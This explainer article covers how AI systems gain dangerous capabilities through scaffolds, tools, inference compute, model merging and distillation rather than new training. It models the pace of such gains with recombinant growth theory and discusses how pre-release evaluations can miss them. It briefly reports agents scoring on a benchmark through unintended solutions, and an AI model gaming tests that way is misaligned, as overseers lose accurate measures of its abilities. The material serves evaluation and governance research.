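# Dangerous AI capabilities gained by combining existing models and tools rather than by new training

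## What counts as a gain without new training

Artificial intelligence (AI) models acquire most of their abilities in training, when a developer uses very large amounts of data to adjust billions of numerical parameters called weights. Training a leading model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The weights usually stay fixed after release, but people can still make the model more capable by connecting it to a search engine, letting it work longer on each problem, writing software that takes it through a job in steps, or having several models share the job. These changes cost far less than training, and both the developer and outsiders can make them.

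This matters for safety because developers look for dangerous abilities mainly before release, and some laws set developers' duties by how much computing they used for training. Both practices are based on the assumption that training largely determines what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from techniques applied after the main phase of training and from extra computing when the model is used. To find out whether dangerous abilities also arise this way, how quickly, and whether rules based on training miss them, researchers need some agreement on which improvements count.

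### The same model in four arrangements

Suppose someone asks which of the ferries that served a small Scottish island in the 1950s was the newest, and which shipyard built it. The simplest way to answer is to use a base model, which here means a trained model as its developer releases it, without added tools or surrounding software. (Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a model that has been through only the first phase of training.) The model answers from whatever its weights retain about ferries, and may well give a plausible but wrong name.

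That answer depends on two quantities, training compute and inference compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train the model. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Inference compute is the computing used each time the model is run. Developers often measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A direct answer takes few tokens.

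Now the user adds a search tool. A language model only produces text, so a separate program has to recognise a search request in that text, send it to a search engine and return the results to the model. This kind of software is called a scaffold, or harness. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds on a public leaderboard, write that a scaffold usually includes tools, standing instructions, memory management and rules for choosing between several candidate answers.

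A model and a scaffold that runs it in a loop form an agent, which carries out a task over many steps. For the ferry question, the agent might be instructed to list every vessel on the route, look up each building date in two sources, and search again where the sources disagree. The agent may use a hundred times as many tokens as the direct answer did, but the model's weights have not changed. A second model can be added to check the answer for mistakes or take over part of the search. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the word "system" for integrated setups like these, in which one or more models work with other components.

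Developers publish such comparisons for ordinary tests, and R&D World (2026) tabulated several. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, the same model scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% in a multi-agent setup. Tools can also close the gap between models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 57.9% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, slightly above the 56.8% that Mythos Preview, a generally stronger model, scored without them.

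Part of such a gain can be spurious. In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that an improved check had flagged 11 more multi-agent BrowseComp answers that came from unintended solutions. When the company blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved eight of the 11. The corrected scores were 83.73% for a single agent and 86.57% for several, so most of the difference remained.

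### Inference, systems and asset gains

*Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides the most developed vocabulary for these improvements. Its definitions are useful independently of its proposals for governing AI beyond the model itself. It defines a non-model gain as an improvement in capability that does not come from pre-training (the first and largest phase of training) or from standard post-training (the refinement that follows).

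Inference gain comes from using more compute when a model runs. The model can reason at greater length, or make many attempts and have a program pick the best. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, a small model that matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when researchers applied a more elaborate method of using inference compute. This complicates safety policy because Qwen3-4B is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its parameters.

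A systems gain comes from the scaffold people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and teams of agents. Goemans and colleagues' main example is Big Sleep, a Google system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Most systems built on leading models do nothing comparable. Goemans and colleagues accept that ordinary tool use and prompting are now so common that they no longer alter a model's risk, and they focus on the minority of scaffolds that produce new capabilities.

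Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers lacked, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or specialised hardware. If the person asking about ferries worked for the shipping line and gave the model the company's unpublished yard records, the improvement would be an asset gain. This is the hardest category to measure, because the people who hold such assets rarely let others test with them. It also involves far fewer actors than the other categories.

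These categories overlap in practice. Goemans and colleagues note that capability breakthroughs often combine several kinds of gain, and a recent experiment shows how hard they are to separate. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared versions of a scaffold around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on puzzle games, holding the model and its reasoning setting fixed. One version, which had the agent stop, report a difficulty and then continue, used more tokens than the plain version in every comparison. On one set of games, four scaffolds ranked in the same order by average score as by average cost. The better scaffolds may therefore have worked partly by making the model think more, in which case some of the systems gain was an inference gain. It is also possible that higher scores led to higher costs, because an agent that gets further into a game can keep running up costs. Comparisons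 of scaffolds that do not report costs leave this question open.

### Cases that strain the definition

Giving a model a search tool clearly involves no new training. Several other common techniques are harder to classify because they change the model's weights but would add very little to any total of training compute.

| Technique | New weights? | New training? | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
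| Narrow fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, usually a little | Systems gain |
| Merging two models' weights | Yes | No | Unsettled |
| Distillation | Yes, in the student model | Yes, on a stronger model's outputs | Model gain for the student |
| Reinforcement learning for long reasoning | Yes | Yes, often a great deal | Model gain that makes later inference gains larger |
| Scaffold written by a stronger model | No | No | Systems gain |

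Narrow fine-tuning means further training on a small body of material for one purpose, such as medical images. Although it is training, Goemans and colleagues class it as a systems gain. They separate the standard preparation of a model from bespoke changes made afterwards, so their boundary depends more on who makes a change and when than on whether the model's weights change. There is a practical case for this boundary. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed improvements of this kind in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and found that the fine-tuning some of them need typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. A test at release would also miss such a change, just as it would miss a new scaffold. The drawback is that bespoke techniques can become standard over time, which shifts the boundary.

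Merging combines the weights of two models, usually fine-tuned versions of the same original, in the simplest case by averaging them. It involves no training data and no learning. For two models of 100 billion parameters each, a plain average takes about 200 billion operations, hundreds of trillions of times fewer than the largest training runs. The merged model may combine skills that the two models had separately. The taxonomy doesn't clearly classify this as a model gain or a systems gain, because the merged model has new weights but was made without training. For someone worried about what happens after release, though, merging belongs with the systems gains.

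Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to fine-tune another model, DeepSeek-V3, for roughly $10,000, excluding the cost of V3's pre-training. Other researchers have used as few as 1,000 examples for distillation. Because training improves the student's weights, this is strictly speaking a model gain. Distillation cannot directly improve the best models, because it needs a better model to copy, but it can spread an advanced ability to many weaker ones while adding almost nothing to their training compute.

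A stronger model can also help a weaker one without changing its weights. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI coding systems wrote scaffolds for two other models. The weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, improved on every test. The stronger one, Gemini-3.5-flash, improved on essentially one and got worse at tasks it already did well. The paper attributes GPT-5.4-mini's improvement mainly to more reliable use of skills it already had, such as keeping to an answer format. The scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini also relied more on ordinary code, and where code solves part of the task, the capability belongs more to the system than to the model.

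The evidence so far is mixed on whether new models will eventually learn through training to do what earlier models needed a scaffold to do. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained student models to reproduce the results of scaffolded teacher models. Students the same size as their teachers performed worse than them, but larger students, simpler scaffolds and longer reasoning narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also gives a mathematical argument that a gap can persist. It shows that a scaffold that carries out a search can solve problems whose solutions a student with only short reasoning cannot represent. The argument relies on the unproved assumption that NL, a class of problems solvable with very little memory, is not contained in TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by very shallow circuits.

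Reinforcement learning for reasoning also blurs the line between gains from training and gains without it. A developer rewards the model for correct answers to mathematics or coding problems, and the model learns to produce long chains of intermediate steps. This is training, sometimes on a large scale, and its compute belongs in the developer's total. The benefit appears mostly in use, when somebody pays for the compute to generate the long chains. According to Goemans and colleagues, extra inference compute did little for earlier models, and reinforcement learning made it worthwhile. A developer can also train a model to make better use of a scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside its own coding scaffold, Claude Code, and adjust each to suit the other, though their data do not establish that this explains the pair's unusually good results.

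A non-model gain therefore usually depends on the model. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of scientific idea generation, compared 28 models with and without tools. With tools, the weakest quarter scored 0.18 points lower on average, and the strongest quarter scored 0.76 points higher. *AI4AI at Test-Time* found the opposite pattern, with the weaker model benefiting more. The differences between the tasks are enough to explain this, because open-ended tools help a model that can use them well, whereas step-by-step guidance adds little for a model that already scores near the maximum. In both cases the size of the gain depends on the combination of model and scaffold, so a figure measured with one model may not hold for another.

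### Dangerous capabilities and how developers judge them

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to serious harm. The two kinds that get the most attention are cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and biological ones, such as helping someone make a weapon from a pathogen. Calling a capability dangerous does not imply that anyone intends harm, since an agent that finds software flaws is as useful to people who repair software as to those who attack it.

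Developers turn this idea into thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 sets out two for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It meets the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new weapons. Anthropic judges that Opus 5 has not reached the higher threshold. It concedes that it is difficult to be fully confident about the lower one, but it treats Opus 5 as having reached it and applies the corresponding protections as a precaution.

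Both thresholds concern what people could do with the model's help, which depends on the tools, time and software they have. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how well, "in specific conditions". Evaluators try to test models under favourable conditions, which is called elicitation. They cannot try everything, so a scaffold they did not use may later reveal an ability that the tests missed.

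### What a jump is

The worrying event is a jump, meaning that a system crosses a threshold of dangerous capability sooner than evaluators expected. Because the definition depends on expectations, a skill can improve steadily and still produce a jump if evaluators were measuring something else.

Researchers have argued for years about a related topic, emergent abilities, which are skills that are absent in small models and seem to appear suddenly in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the suddenness might be an artefact of scoring. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which a pass mark turns a smooth underlying score into a jump from 0 to 1.

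That does not account for every case. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, rescored two knowledge tests with continuous measures and still found a tipping point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks, including modular arithmetic, on which even partial-credit scores rose sharply, so some jumps are probably real. The most relevant example of a jump without new training comes from Bengio and colleagues, who mention that models became abruptly better at adding large numbers once users instructed them to work step by step.

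When a task has many stages, small improvements at each stage can produce large jumps in overall success. Suppose a task has eight stages, all of which must succeed, and an agent succeeds at each with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is *p*⁸, which is about 17% when *p* is 80%, 27% at 85%, 43% at 90% and 66% at 95%. Successive five-point improvements per stage therefore raise the overall success rate by 10, 16 and then 23 points. An evaluator's alarm set at 50% overall success would go off only after the third improvement.

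*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) relates an agent's reliability per step to the length of the tasks it can complete. If the agent completes each step with probability *p*, the longest task it can complete with probability *s* has roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For an even chance of success, 80% reliability per step allows about three steps, 95% allows about 13, and 99% allows about 69. When reliability is already high, a small improvement therefore allows much longer tasks.

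### When the stages are not independent

Independence means that success at one stage does not change the chance of success at the next. The calculation also assumes that every stage is equally hard and that a single failure ends the attempt. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a model of this type fitted agents' results on 170 mostly technical tasks reasonably well. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with length measured by the time a human would need, doubling the task's length squares the probability of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

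The first complication is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks are so easy that no stage ever fails, and that in the other half each stage succeeds 60% of the time. The average per stage is still 80%, but the agent now completes about 51% of tasks instead of 17%. If the hard half improves to 90% per stage, the average becomes 95% and completion rises to about 72%, a gain of 21 points instead of 49.

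*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate during a task, implies a factor of about three. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

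Other effects make long tasks harder than the product of the steps' success rates implies. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with number values and had them keep a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models trained to reason before answering were largely unaffected. Zhao tested whether the same steps become harder inside a longer task. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, got 24 arithmetic steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. A follow-up experiment traced most of the drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

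An agent that can recover from mistakes is more likely to finish a task. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs of an older and a newer model and noticed that the newer one adapted after an error, while the older one tended to repeat the action that had failed. A scaffold can supply some of this ability. If it detects each failure and allows one fresh attempt, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the success rate rises from 80% to 96% for each stage and from 17% to 72% for the eight-stage task, with the same base model. Both conditions are hard to meet, because many failures produce no visible sign and a model that misunderstood a stage once is likely to misunderstand it again.

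One weak stage can hide almost all of a system's strength at the others. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time at seven stages of a task and 10% of the time at the eighth, it finishes the task about 7% of the time. Improving the seven strong stages can never raise this above 10%, but a single tool that brings the weak stage up to 95% raises it to 66%.

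## What recombinant growth theory predicts about the pace

The time it takes to find a tool that fixes a system's weakest stage depends on how many combinations of models and tools people can try, how many of those work, and the resources each attempt takes. Economists have studied the same problem for technology as a whole since the 1990s. In their models of recombinant growth, people form new ideas by combining old ones, and each success adds to the ideas they can combine next.

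### Weitzman's model

In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) compared research to an agricultural station that breeds new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. One of his examples from technology was Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, a review of such models, recounts that Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of his apparatus before one worked. The finished bulb then became a component of desk lamps, spotlights and headlights.

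*On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models* (Privileggi, 2010) models new ideas as successful pairings of existing ones. A stock of *A* ideas contains *A*(*A* − 1)/2 pairs, because each idea can pair with *A* − 1 others and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Researchers have already tried the earlier pairs, so the new candidates are the pairs that include a recently added idea. If the stock rises from 10 ideas to 12, the number of pairs rises from 45 to 66, which gives 21 new candidates. Twenty of them join a new idea to an old one, and one joins the two new ideas. If there are *H* new candidates and a fraction π of them succeed, the stock grows by π*H*.

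Suppose that one candidate in seven succeeds, rounding down:

| Ideas in stock | New pairs to try | Successes | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21 | 3 | 25% |
| 15 | 39 | 5 | 33% |
| 20 | 85 | 12 | 60% |
| 32 | 306 | 43 | 134% |
| 75 | 2,279 | 325 | 433% |

Growth speeds up even though the success rate stays the same, because the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of ideas. The stock of ideas must be large enough for this to happen. An idea that joins a stock of *A* ideas creates about *A* new pairs, which lead to about π*A* further successes, where π is the success rate. If π*A* is well below one, each round adds less than the round before and the process dies out. With a success rate of one in 50, for example, the 21 new pairs in the first row would yield less than half a success on average.

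### The cost of developing each candidate

The example so far assumes that trials cost nothing. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives a similar example in which each trial costs $1 million, starting with 100 ideas and a 1% success rate. If the United States had devoted its whole 2020 output of $21 trillion to research, it could have tried 21 million combinations in a year. By the fifth period there are 1.6 million combinations to try, which would take less than 10% of that output. In the sixth there are 153 million, too many for the country to try them all, and from then on the pace depends on how many trials it can pay for.

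*Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) states the limit more generally. A candidate's chance of success, π, rises with the amount researchers spend on developing it. If they spread a budget *J* evenly over *H* candidates, each candidate gets *J*/*H*, which shrinks as *H* grows, and the number of successes is *H* × π(*J*/*H*).

Suppose a budget of 100 units is split evenly among candidates, and a candidate receiving *x* units succeeds with probability *x*/(*x* + 10). Ten candidates get 10 units each and produce five successes on average. A hundred candidates produce about 9.1, a thousand produce about 9.9, and no number of candidates can produce more than 10. Doubling the budget raises the average for a thousand candidates to 19.6. When each candidate gets very little, its chance of success is nearly proportional to what it gets, so the number of successes depends almost entirely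 on the total budget.

Weitzman's main conclusion is that the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, rather than the supply of potential ideas, ultimately limits growth. Growth can still continue because new knowledge raises output, which can fund more research. If a constant share of output goes to research, the research budget grows along with the stock of knowledge, and both settle into growth at a steady percentage rate. Weitzman assumed that the share was constant. Tsur and Zemel found that an economy planned for long-term welfare would eventually devote a constant share to research, provided it was productive enough and started with enough capital. Otherwise it would stagnate.

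Steady growth also requires the cost of a success to level off. Growth can stop if combining ideas keeps getting harder, and can in principle become infinite if it keeps getting easier. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* reports that Weitzman identified the conditions for each possibility but could not say which one holds in reality.

### The adjacent possible

A related family of models leaves out development costs and produces much more abrupt growth. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. The TAP equation, based on his theory, describes how the number of existing things grows as people or natural processes combine them. According to *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (Andrecut, 2023), the equation was first meant to explain the explosion of new goods in the industrial revolution. Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman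 developed that explanation in a 2019 working paper and argued that an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere at some time. In their account, people tinker at random with the objects around them and sometimes notice a useful result.

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write the equation as

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ C(*M*ₜ, *i*), with the sum running from *i* = 2 to *M*ₜ.

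Here *M*ₜ is the number of items at step *t*, and μ is the fraction that disappears at each step. C(*M*ₜ, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *M*ₜ, and αᵢ is the fraction of those choices that produce something new. Unlike Weitzman's basic example, the equation includes combinations of three or more items.

If every combination succeeds and nothing disappears, two items become 3, then 7, then 127, and then more than 10³⁸. At lower success rates, the number stays nearly flat for a long time before it explodes. Starting from two items with a success rate of 1%, the number takes 85 steps to pass ten billion, and nearly all of the growth comes at the end. With a success rate of 0.01%, it takes 7,800 steps. The rise is sudden because each additional item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, since it can replace an existing item in any of them. The wait for each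 new item is therefore at most half as long as the one before.

In one variant, Cortês and colleagues also let individual items give rise to new ones, at a rate of 1% per step, and set the success rate for combinations at one in a million. The number of items then grows along a smooth exponential curve for about 210 steps, until there are around 17 items and combinations become the main source of growth. The curve gives "essentially no warning" of this change, so a forecaster who fitted a trend to the first 200 steps would find an excellent fit and still fail to predict it.

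There are good reasons not to read the equation as a forecast. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) applies it to molecules, living species and human tools, and claims only a rough fit for each. Many histories show a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, so a rough fit is weak evidence for this particular mechanism. More importantly, the equation doesn't limit how many combinations people can test. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors sets that limit, but they leave it for later work. Without a limit, the explosive phase describes how many things could exist, and Weitzman's argument about costs applies to it in full.

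### When only the best combination counts

Weitzman's model and the TAP equation both count successes, but people often use only the best option they have. The light bulb mattered because it was better than the candle, and having a second source of light was worth much less. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, therefore gives each combination a random quality and tracks the best one found so far. Most combinations are poor, and Jones repeats the economist George Akerlof's example of chicken ice cream.

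Suppose that the quality of combinations follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of one exceeding quality *x* is e^(−*x*). Each extra unit of quality makes combinations about 2.7 times rarer. Among *K* combinations, about *K*e^(−*x*) will exceed quality *x*. The best will usually lie near the level that only one is expected to exceed, and setting *K*e^(−*x*) equal to 1 gives *x* = ln *K*. Each thousandfold increase in combinations therefore adds about 6.9 to the best quality, which is about 6.9 for a thousand combinations, 13.8 for a million and 20.7 for a billion.

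Jones then lets the number of combinations grow exponentially with the number of ingredients. If a recipe can include or omit each of *N* ingredients, there are 2ᴺ possible recipes, and the best has a quality of about 0.69*N*. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 raises the number of recipes from about a million to about a trillion but only doubles the quality of the best one. If the number of ingredients grows by 5% a year, so does the best quality. Growth is steady because the growing rarity of better recipes offsets the rapid increase in combinations.

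That result depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very good combinations become rare. Jones works out several cases:

| Distribution of quality | The best of *K* combinations grows like | Result if ingredients grow at a steady percentage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | log(log *K*) | The best improves by constant amounts, so its percentage growth slows |
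| Normal | the square root of log *K* | Steady growth at half the ingredients' rate |
| Exponential | log *K* | Steady growth at the ingredients' rate |
| Lognormal | e raised to the square root of log *K* | Growth that keeps accelerating |
| Pareto (thick tail) | a fixed power of *K* | Explosive growth |

Jones also offers some evidence about which case applies to technology in general. If the tail is thick, each improvement tends to be large and a constant number per year is enough for steady growth, whereas a thin tail makes improvements small, so steady growth requires more of them each year. Annual counts of patents and scientific publications have risen sharply, which favours a thin tail, although patent counts also respond to changes in the law and companies' filing habits.

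This steady growth requires researchers to learn the quality of every recipe their ingredients allow, but the number of recipes grows far faster than any budget. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the problem with a normal distribution. About one combination in six beats a quality of 1, but beating a quality of 5 takes more than three million attempts on average. If each attempt used real resources, progress would slow. The review therefore interprets Jones as describing two stages, in which researchers first sort through the possibilities at no cost and then spend money only on the promising ones.

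### AI as a search tool

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) examines what happens when AI sorts through possible combinations of ideas. One of its examples is Atomwise, whose software predicts which molecules are worth investigating as drugs. In the paper's model, a researcher with access to *n* ideas faces 2ⁿ possible combinations. A parameter θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the researcher can search them. Discoveries per period are proportional to (2^(θ*n*) − 1)/θ, which approaches 0.69*n* as θ approaches zero.

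Small changes in θ have large effects. When θ is zero, doubling the number of accessible ideas from 20 to 40 doubles discoveries. The same doubling multiplies discoveries by five when θ is 0.1 and by 17 when θ is 0.2. Better search and a larger stock of ideas therefore reinforce each other.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ eventually falls back to zero because the number of combinations outgrows every search technology. Under this assumption, better AI speeds up growth for a time, and then growth returns to its previous rate. If θ stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. In the model, AI that helps researchers find existing knowledge instead raises the long-run growth rate.

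Whether the acceleration is temporary or endless thus depends on an assumption. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* defends it by noting that 266 ideas already have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. But as the review acknowledges, a program that has learned which kinds of combination work doesn't need to examine each one. The size of the search space rules out exhaustive search, but it doesn't establish how long learned shortcuts will keep working.

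*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) examines a different effect of AI, its influence on which kinds of ideas companies try to combine. In the model, combining ideas from distant fields fails more often than combining similar ones but earns more when it works. A successful company has a monopoly until a rival's innovation replaces it. Automating research tasks makes distant combinations relatively easier, which encourages companies to try them, but it also helps rivals innovate faster. Because a distant combination opens up more opportunities for rivals, it can shorten the monopoly of the company that made it.

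In the baseline simulation, companies choose increasingly distant combinations until AI performs about 80% of research tasks, and then somewhat closer ones. In another setting, where distant combinations open up more opportunities and new companies enter more easily, this distance peaks at about 25%. Knowledge growth still keeps rising throughout the baseline simulation because innovations arrive more often, while in the other setting it peaks at about 70% automation. If distant combinations open up no more opportunities than close ones, companies never shift to closer combinations as automation increases.

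### Applying the models to AI systems

None of these papers forecasts dangerous AI capabilities, so applying their growth models to combinations built around AI is an extrapolation. Base models, tools, scaffolds and data sets take the place of ideas, and a trial means combining some of them and testing the result on a task.

The supply of combinations is unlikely to be what holds this process back. Thirty models and 200 tools make 6,000 pairs of one model and one tool, and 597,000 combinations of one model with two tools. A single additional model adds 200 of the former and 19,900 of the latter. What the theories imply about the pace depends on what happens after that:

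| Source | What sets the pace | Implication for combined AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Weitzman | Resources for developing and testing combinations | New abilities arrive in proportion to the number of trials people can afford |
| Cortês and colleagues | The number of components | A long quiet period, then a sudden rise with little warning |
| Jones | How rare very good combinations are | Steady improvement if the tail is thin, acceleration if it is thick |
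| Agrawal and colleagues | How well AI predicts what will work | A faster period that lasts as long as prediction keeps up with the number of combinations |
| Bazzichi and colleagues | How long an innovator stays ahead | More frequent combinations, which may become less ambitious at high levels of automation |

The time steps in these models have no fixed length. A step in the TAP equation could be a week or a decade, so none of the models can give a date until somebody measures the quantities in that model.

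When costs are the limit, the number of successes in a year equals the budget divided by the cost per trial, multiplied by the success rate. A budget of $1 million, a cost of $50 per trial and a success rate of one in 200 would give 100 successes. If the cost per trial then halved every year, successes would double every year on the same budget. Weitzman's limit on how many combinations can be tested would still apply, but it would rise each year. Such a steady fall in cost is more plausible for software, where an agent can run a test in minutes, than for biology, where confirming a prediction may require laboratory work. On this reasoning, combinations with dangerous cyber abilities should appear sooner than combinations with dangerous biological ones.

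Success rates for combinations are hard to obtain from public sources. Leaderboards list the scaffolds that people chose to submit, and failures usually go unreported. Estimating them would require a record of every combination that a group of developers tried.

Jones's model fits dangerous capabilities better than a count of successes does, because a single combination is enough to cross a threshold. Suppose that quality follows the exponential distribution above and the total number of trials grows tenfold every year. The best quality then rises by about 2.3 units a year, and evaluators could estimate when it would reach a given threshold. Even with this steady growth, there is about a 5% chance that the best combination is at least three units better than ln *K*, which puts it more than a year ahead of the trend. A thicker tail would make such jumps larger.

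Measuring the tail would require testing a large random sample of combinations. The test would also need to be hard enough that few systems score close to 100%, because otherwise it couldn't show how much better the best system is than the others.

Finally, researchers would need to know how much of the searching AI does and whether it stays good at it. AI systems already do some of it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, coding systems wrote scaffolds, and automated search for better scaffolds has become a research topic. An experiment could compare combinations chosen by AI with random ones, and repeat the comparison as the number of components grows. If the AI's advantage shrank, that would support the assumption of Agrawal and colleagues that growing complexity eventually outweighs AI's help with the search.

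The most consequential possibility is feedback, in which better combinations of models and tools are also better at finding new combinations. Economists disagree about where this would lead. Bazzichi and colleagues cite work by Jones and Tonetti, in which the tasks hardest to improve hold back overall growth. They contrast it with a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, in which growth can become explosive despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. For AI systems, the bottleneck might be laboratory work, access to computing or the time people need to check results.

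The monopoly effect in *Bridging Distant Ideas* applies to only some of the people who build these systems. A company that sells a scaffold may expect the next model release to make the scaffold redundant, so it has reason to prefer quick, modest projects. Hobbyists and intelligence agencies building for their own use have no monopoly to lose.

### Components that do not fit together

In Jones's model, the quality of one combination gives no information about the quality of another. The parts of an AI system interact more than this model assumes, as the mixed effects of tools in *AgentIdeaBench* showed. Agrawal and colleagues describe such cases using Kauffman's rugged landscape, in which the value of one component depends on which others are present. The more the components interact, the harder it is to find good combinations. If people search by changing one component at a time, the number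 of options they cover grows only in proportion to the number of components, while the total number of combinations grows exponentially.

Similar combinations also tend to give similar results. A thousand scaffolds that differ only in the wording of their instructions are equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent trials, so counting them all overstates the expected progress. But this similarity also makes results easier to predict, which helps an AI searching for combinations.

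Poor fit between components delays an explosion in the TAP equation but does not rule it out. Cortês and colleagues model poor fit by dividing the success rate by a constant for each additional component. Starting from two items, a constant of 10 delays the explosion from step 5 to step 18, and a constant of 100 delays it to step 144. If the components of AI systems behaved like this, incompatibility would delay a sudden rise but not prevent it. Incompatibility would have a larger effect if trials had a budget, because every failed combination would use up money.

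### Tools that become obsolete

Ideas never leave the stock in Weitzman's model, but a scaffold can become unnecessary when a new model does the same job without it. The TAP equation allows for such losses. With two items at the start and a success rate of 1%, a loss of 1% per step eventually eliminates every item. A loss of 0.4% delays the explosion from step 85 to step 167. Even a loss of 0.4999%, just below the critical value of 0.5%, delays it only to step 686. A constant rate of loss therefore either ends growth or postpones it, and very few rates lie in between.

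Other kinds of loss may behave differently. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) cites work in which the ageing of components prevents runaway growth in some cases. AI tools probably become obsolete in batches when a major model comes out, a pattern that neither a constant rate of loss nor gradual ageing describes well.

Obsolescence also matters less for danger than for growth. People may stop building on an outdated scaffold for an old open-weight model, which slows the accumulation of new combinations. But the scaffold and model can still do whatever they could do before, so the best system available to someone with harmful aims does not get worse.

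### A new base model that improves every combination

Jones draws the quality of every combination from one fixed distribution. He defends this assumption by treating the distribution as covering all past and future technologies, which people discover in a certain order. Smartphones, for example, could not come before radio and semiconductors. The assumption fits AI systems less well, because releasing a better base model can raise the quality of most existing combinations at once. In the exponential example, raising the quality of every combination by 2.3 units improves the best one as much as trying ten times as many combinations would.

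New model releases also make combinations easier to test. A developer can often put a new model into an existing scaffold by changing one setting, so people may test hundreds of new combinations within days. Progress would then come in bursts after each release, even if people added new tools at a constant rate.

If a system built from a new model and a new scaffold outperforms last year's system, the model may account for nearly all of the improvement or very little of it. Recombinant growth theory would explain the pace only if the model accounts for very little. Testing the new model with the old scaffold, and the old model with the new scaffold, would help separate their effects.

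## Gains measured as equivalent training compute, and how they build up

Researchers need a common unit to compare the gains from a new scaffold and a new model. In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues used training compute. They defined the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same rise in score without it. Percentage points are a poor choice of unit because five points can be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another.

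### From test scores to training compute

Suppose a family of models scores 40% on a test after training with 10²⁴ FLOP and 50% after training with 10²⁵, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. Giving the model trained with less compute a search tool then raises its score to 47%. Gaining those seven points from training alone would take about five times as much compute (10^0.7), so the tool's compute-equivalent gain is about 5.

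Davidson and colleagues calculated gains from published results rather than new experiments, usually as lower bounds. If a small model with an improvement beats a larger model without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the two models' training compute. Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and about 20 times the training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. There was no significant gain on translation, even though Toolformer could use a translator.

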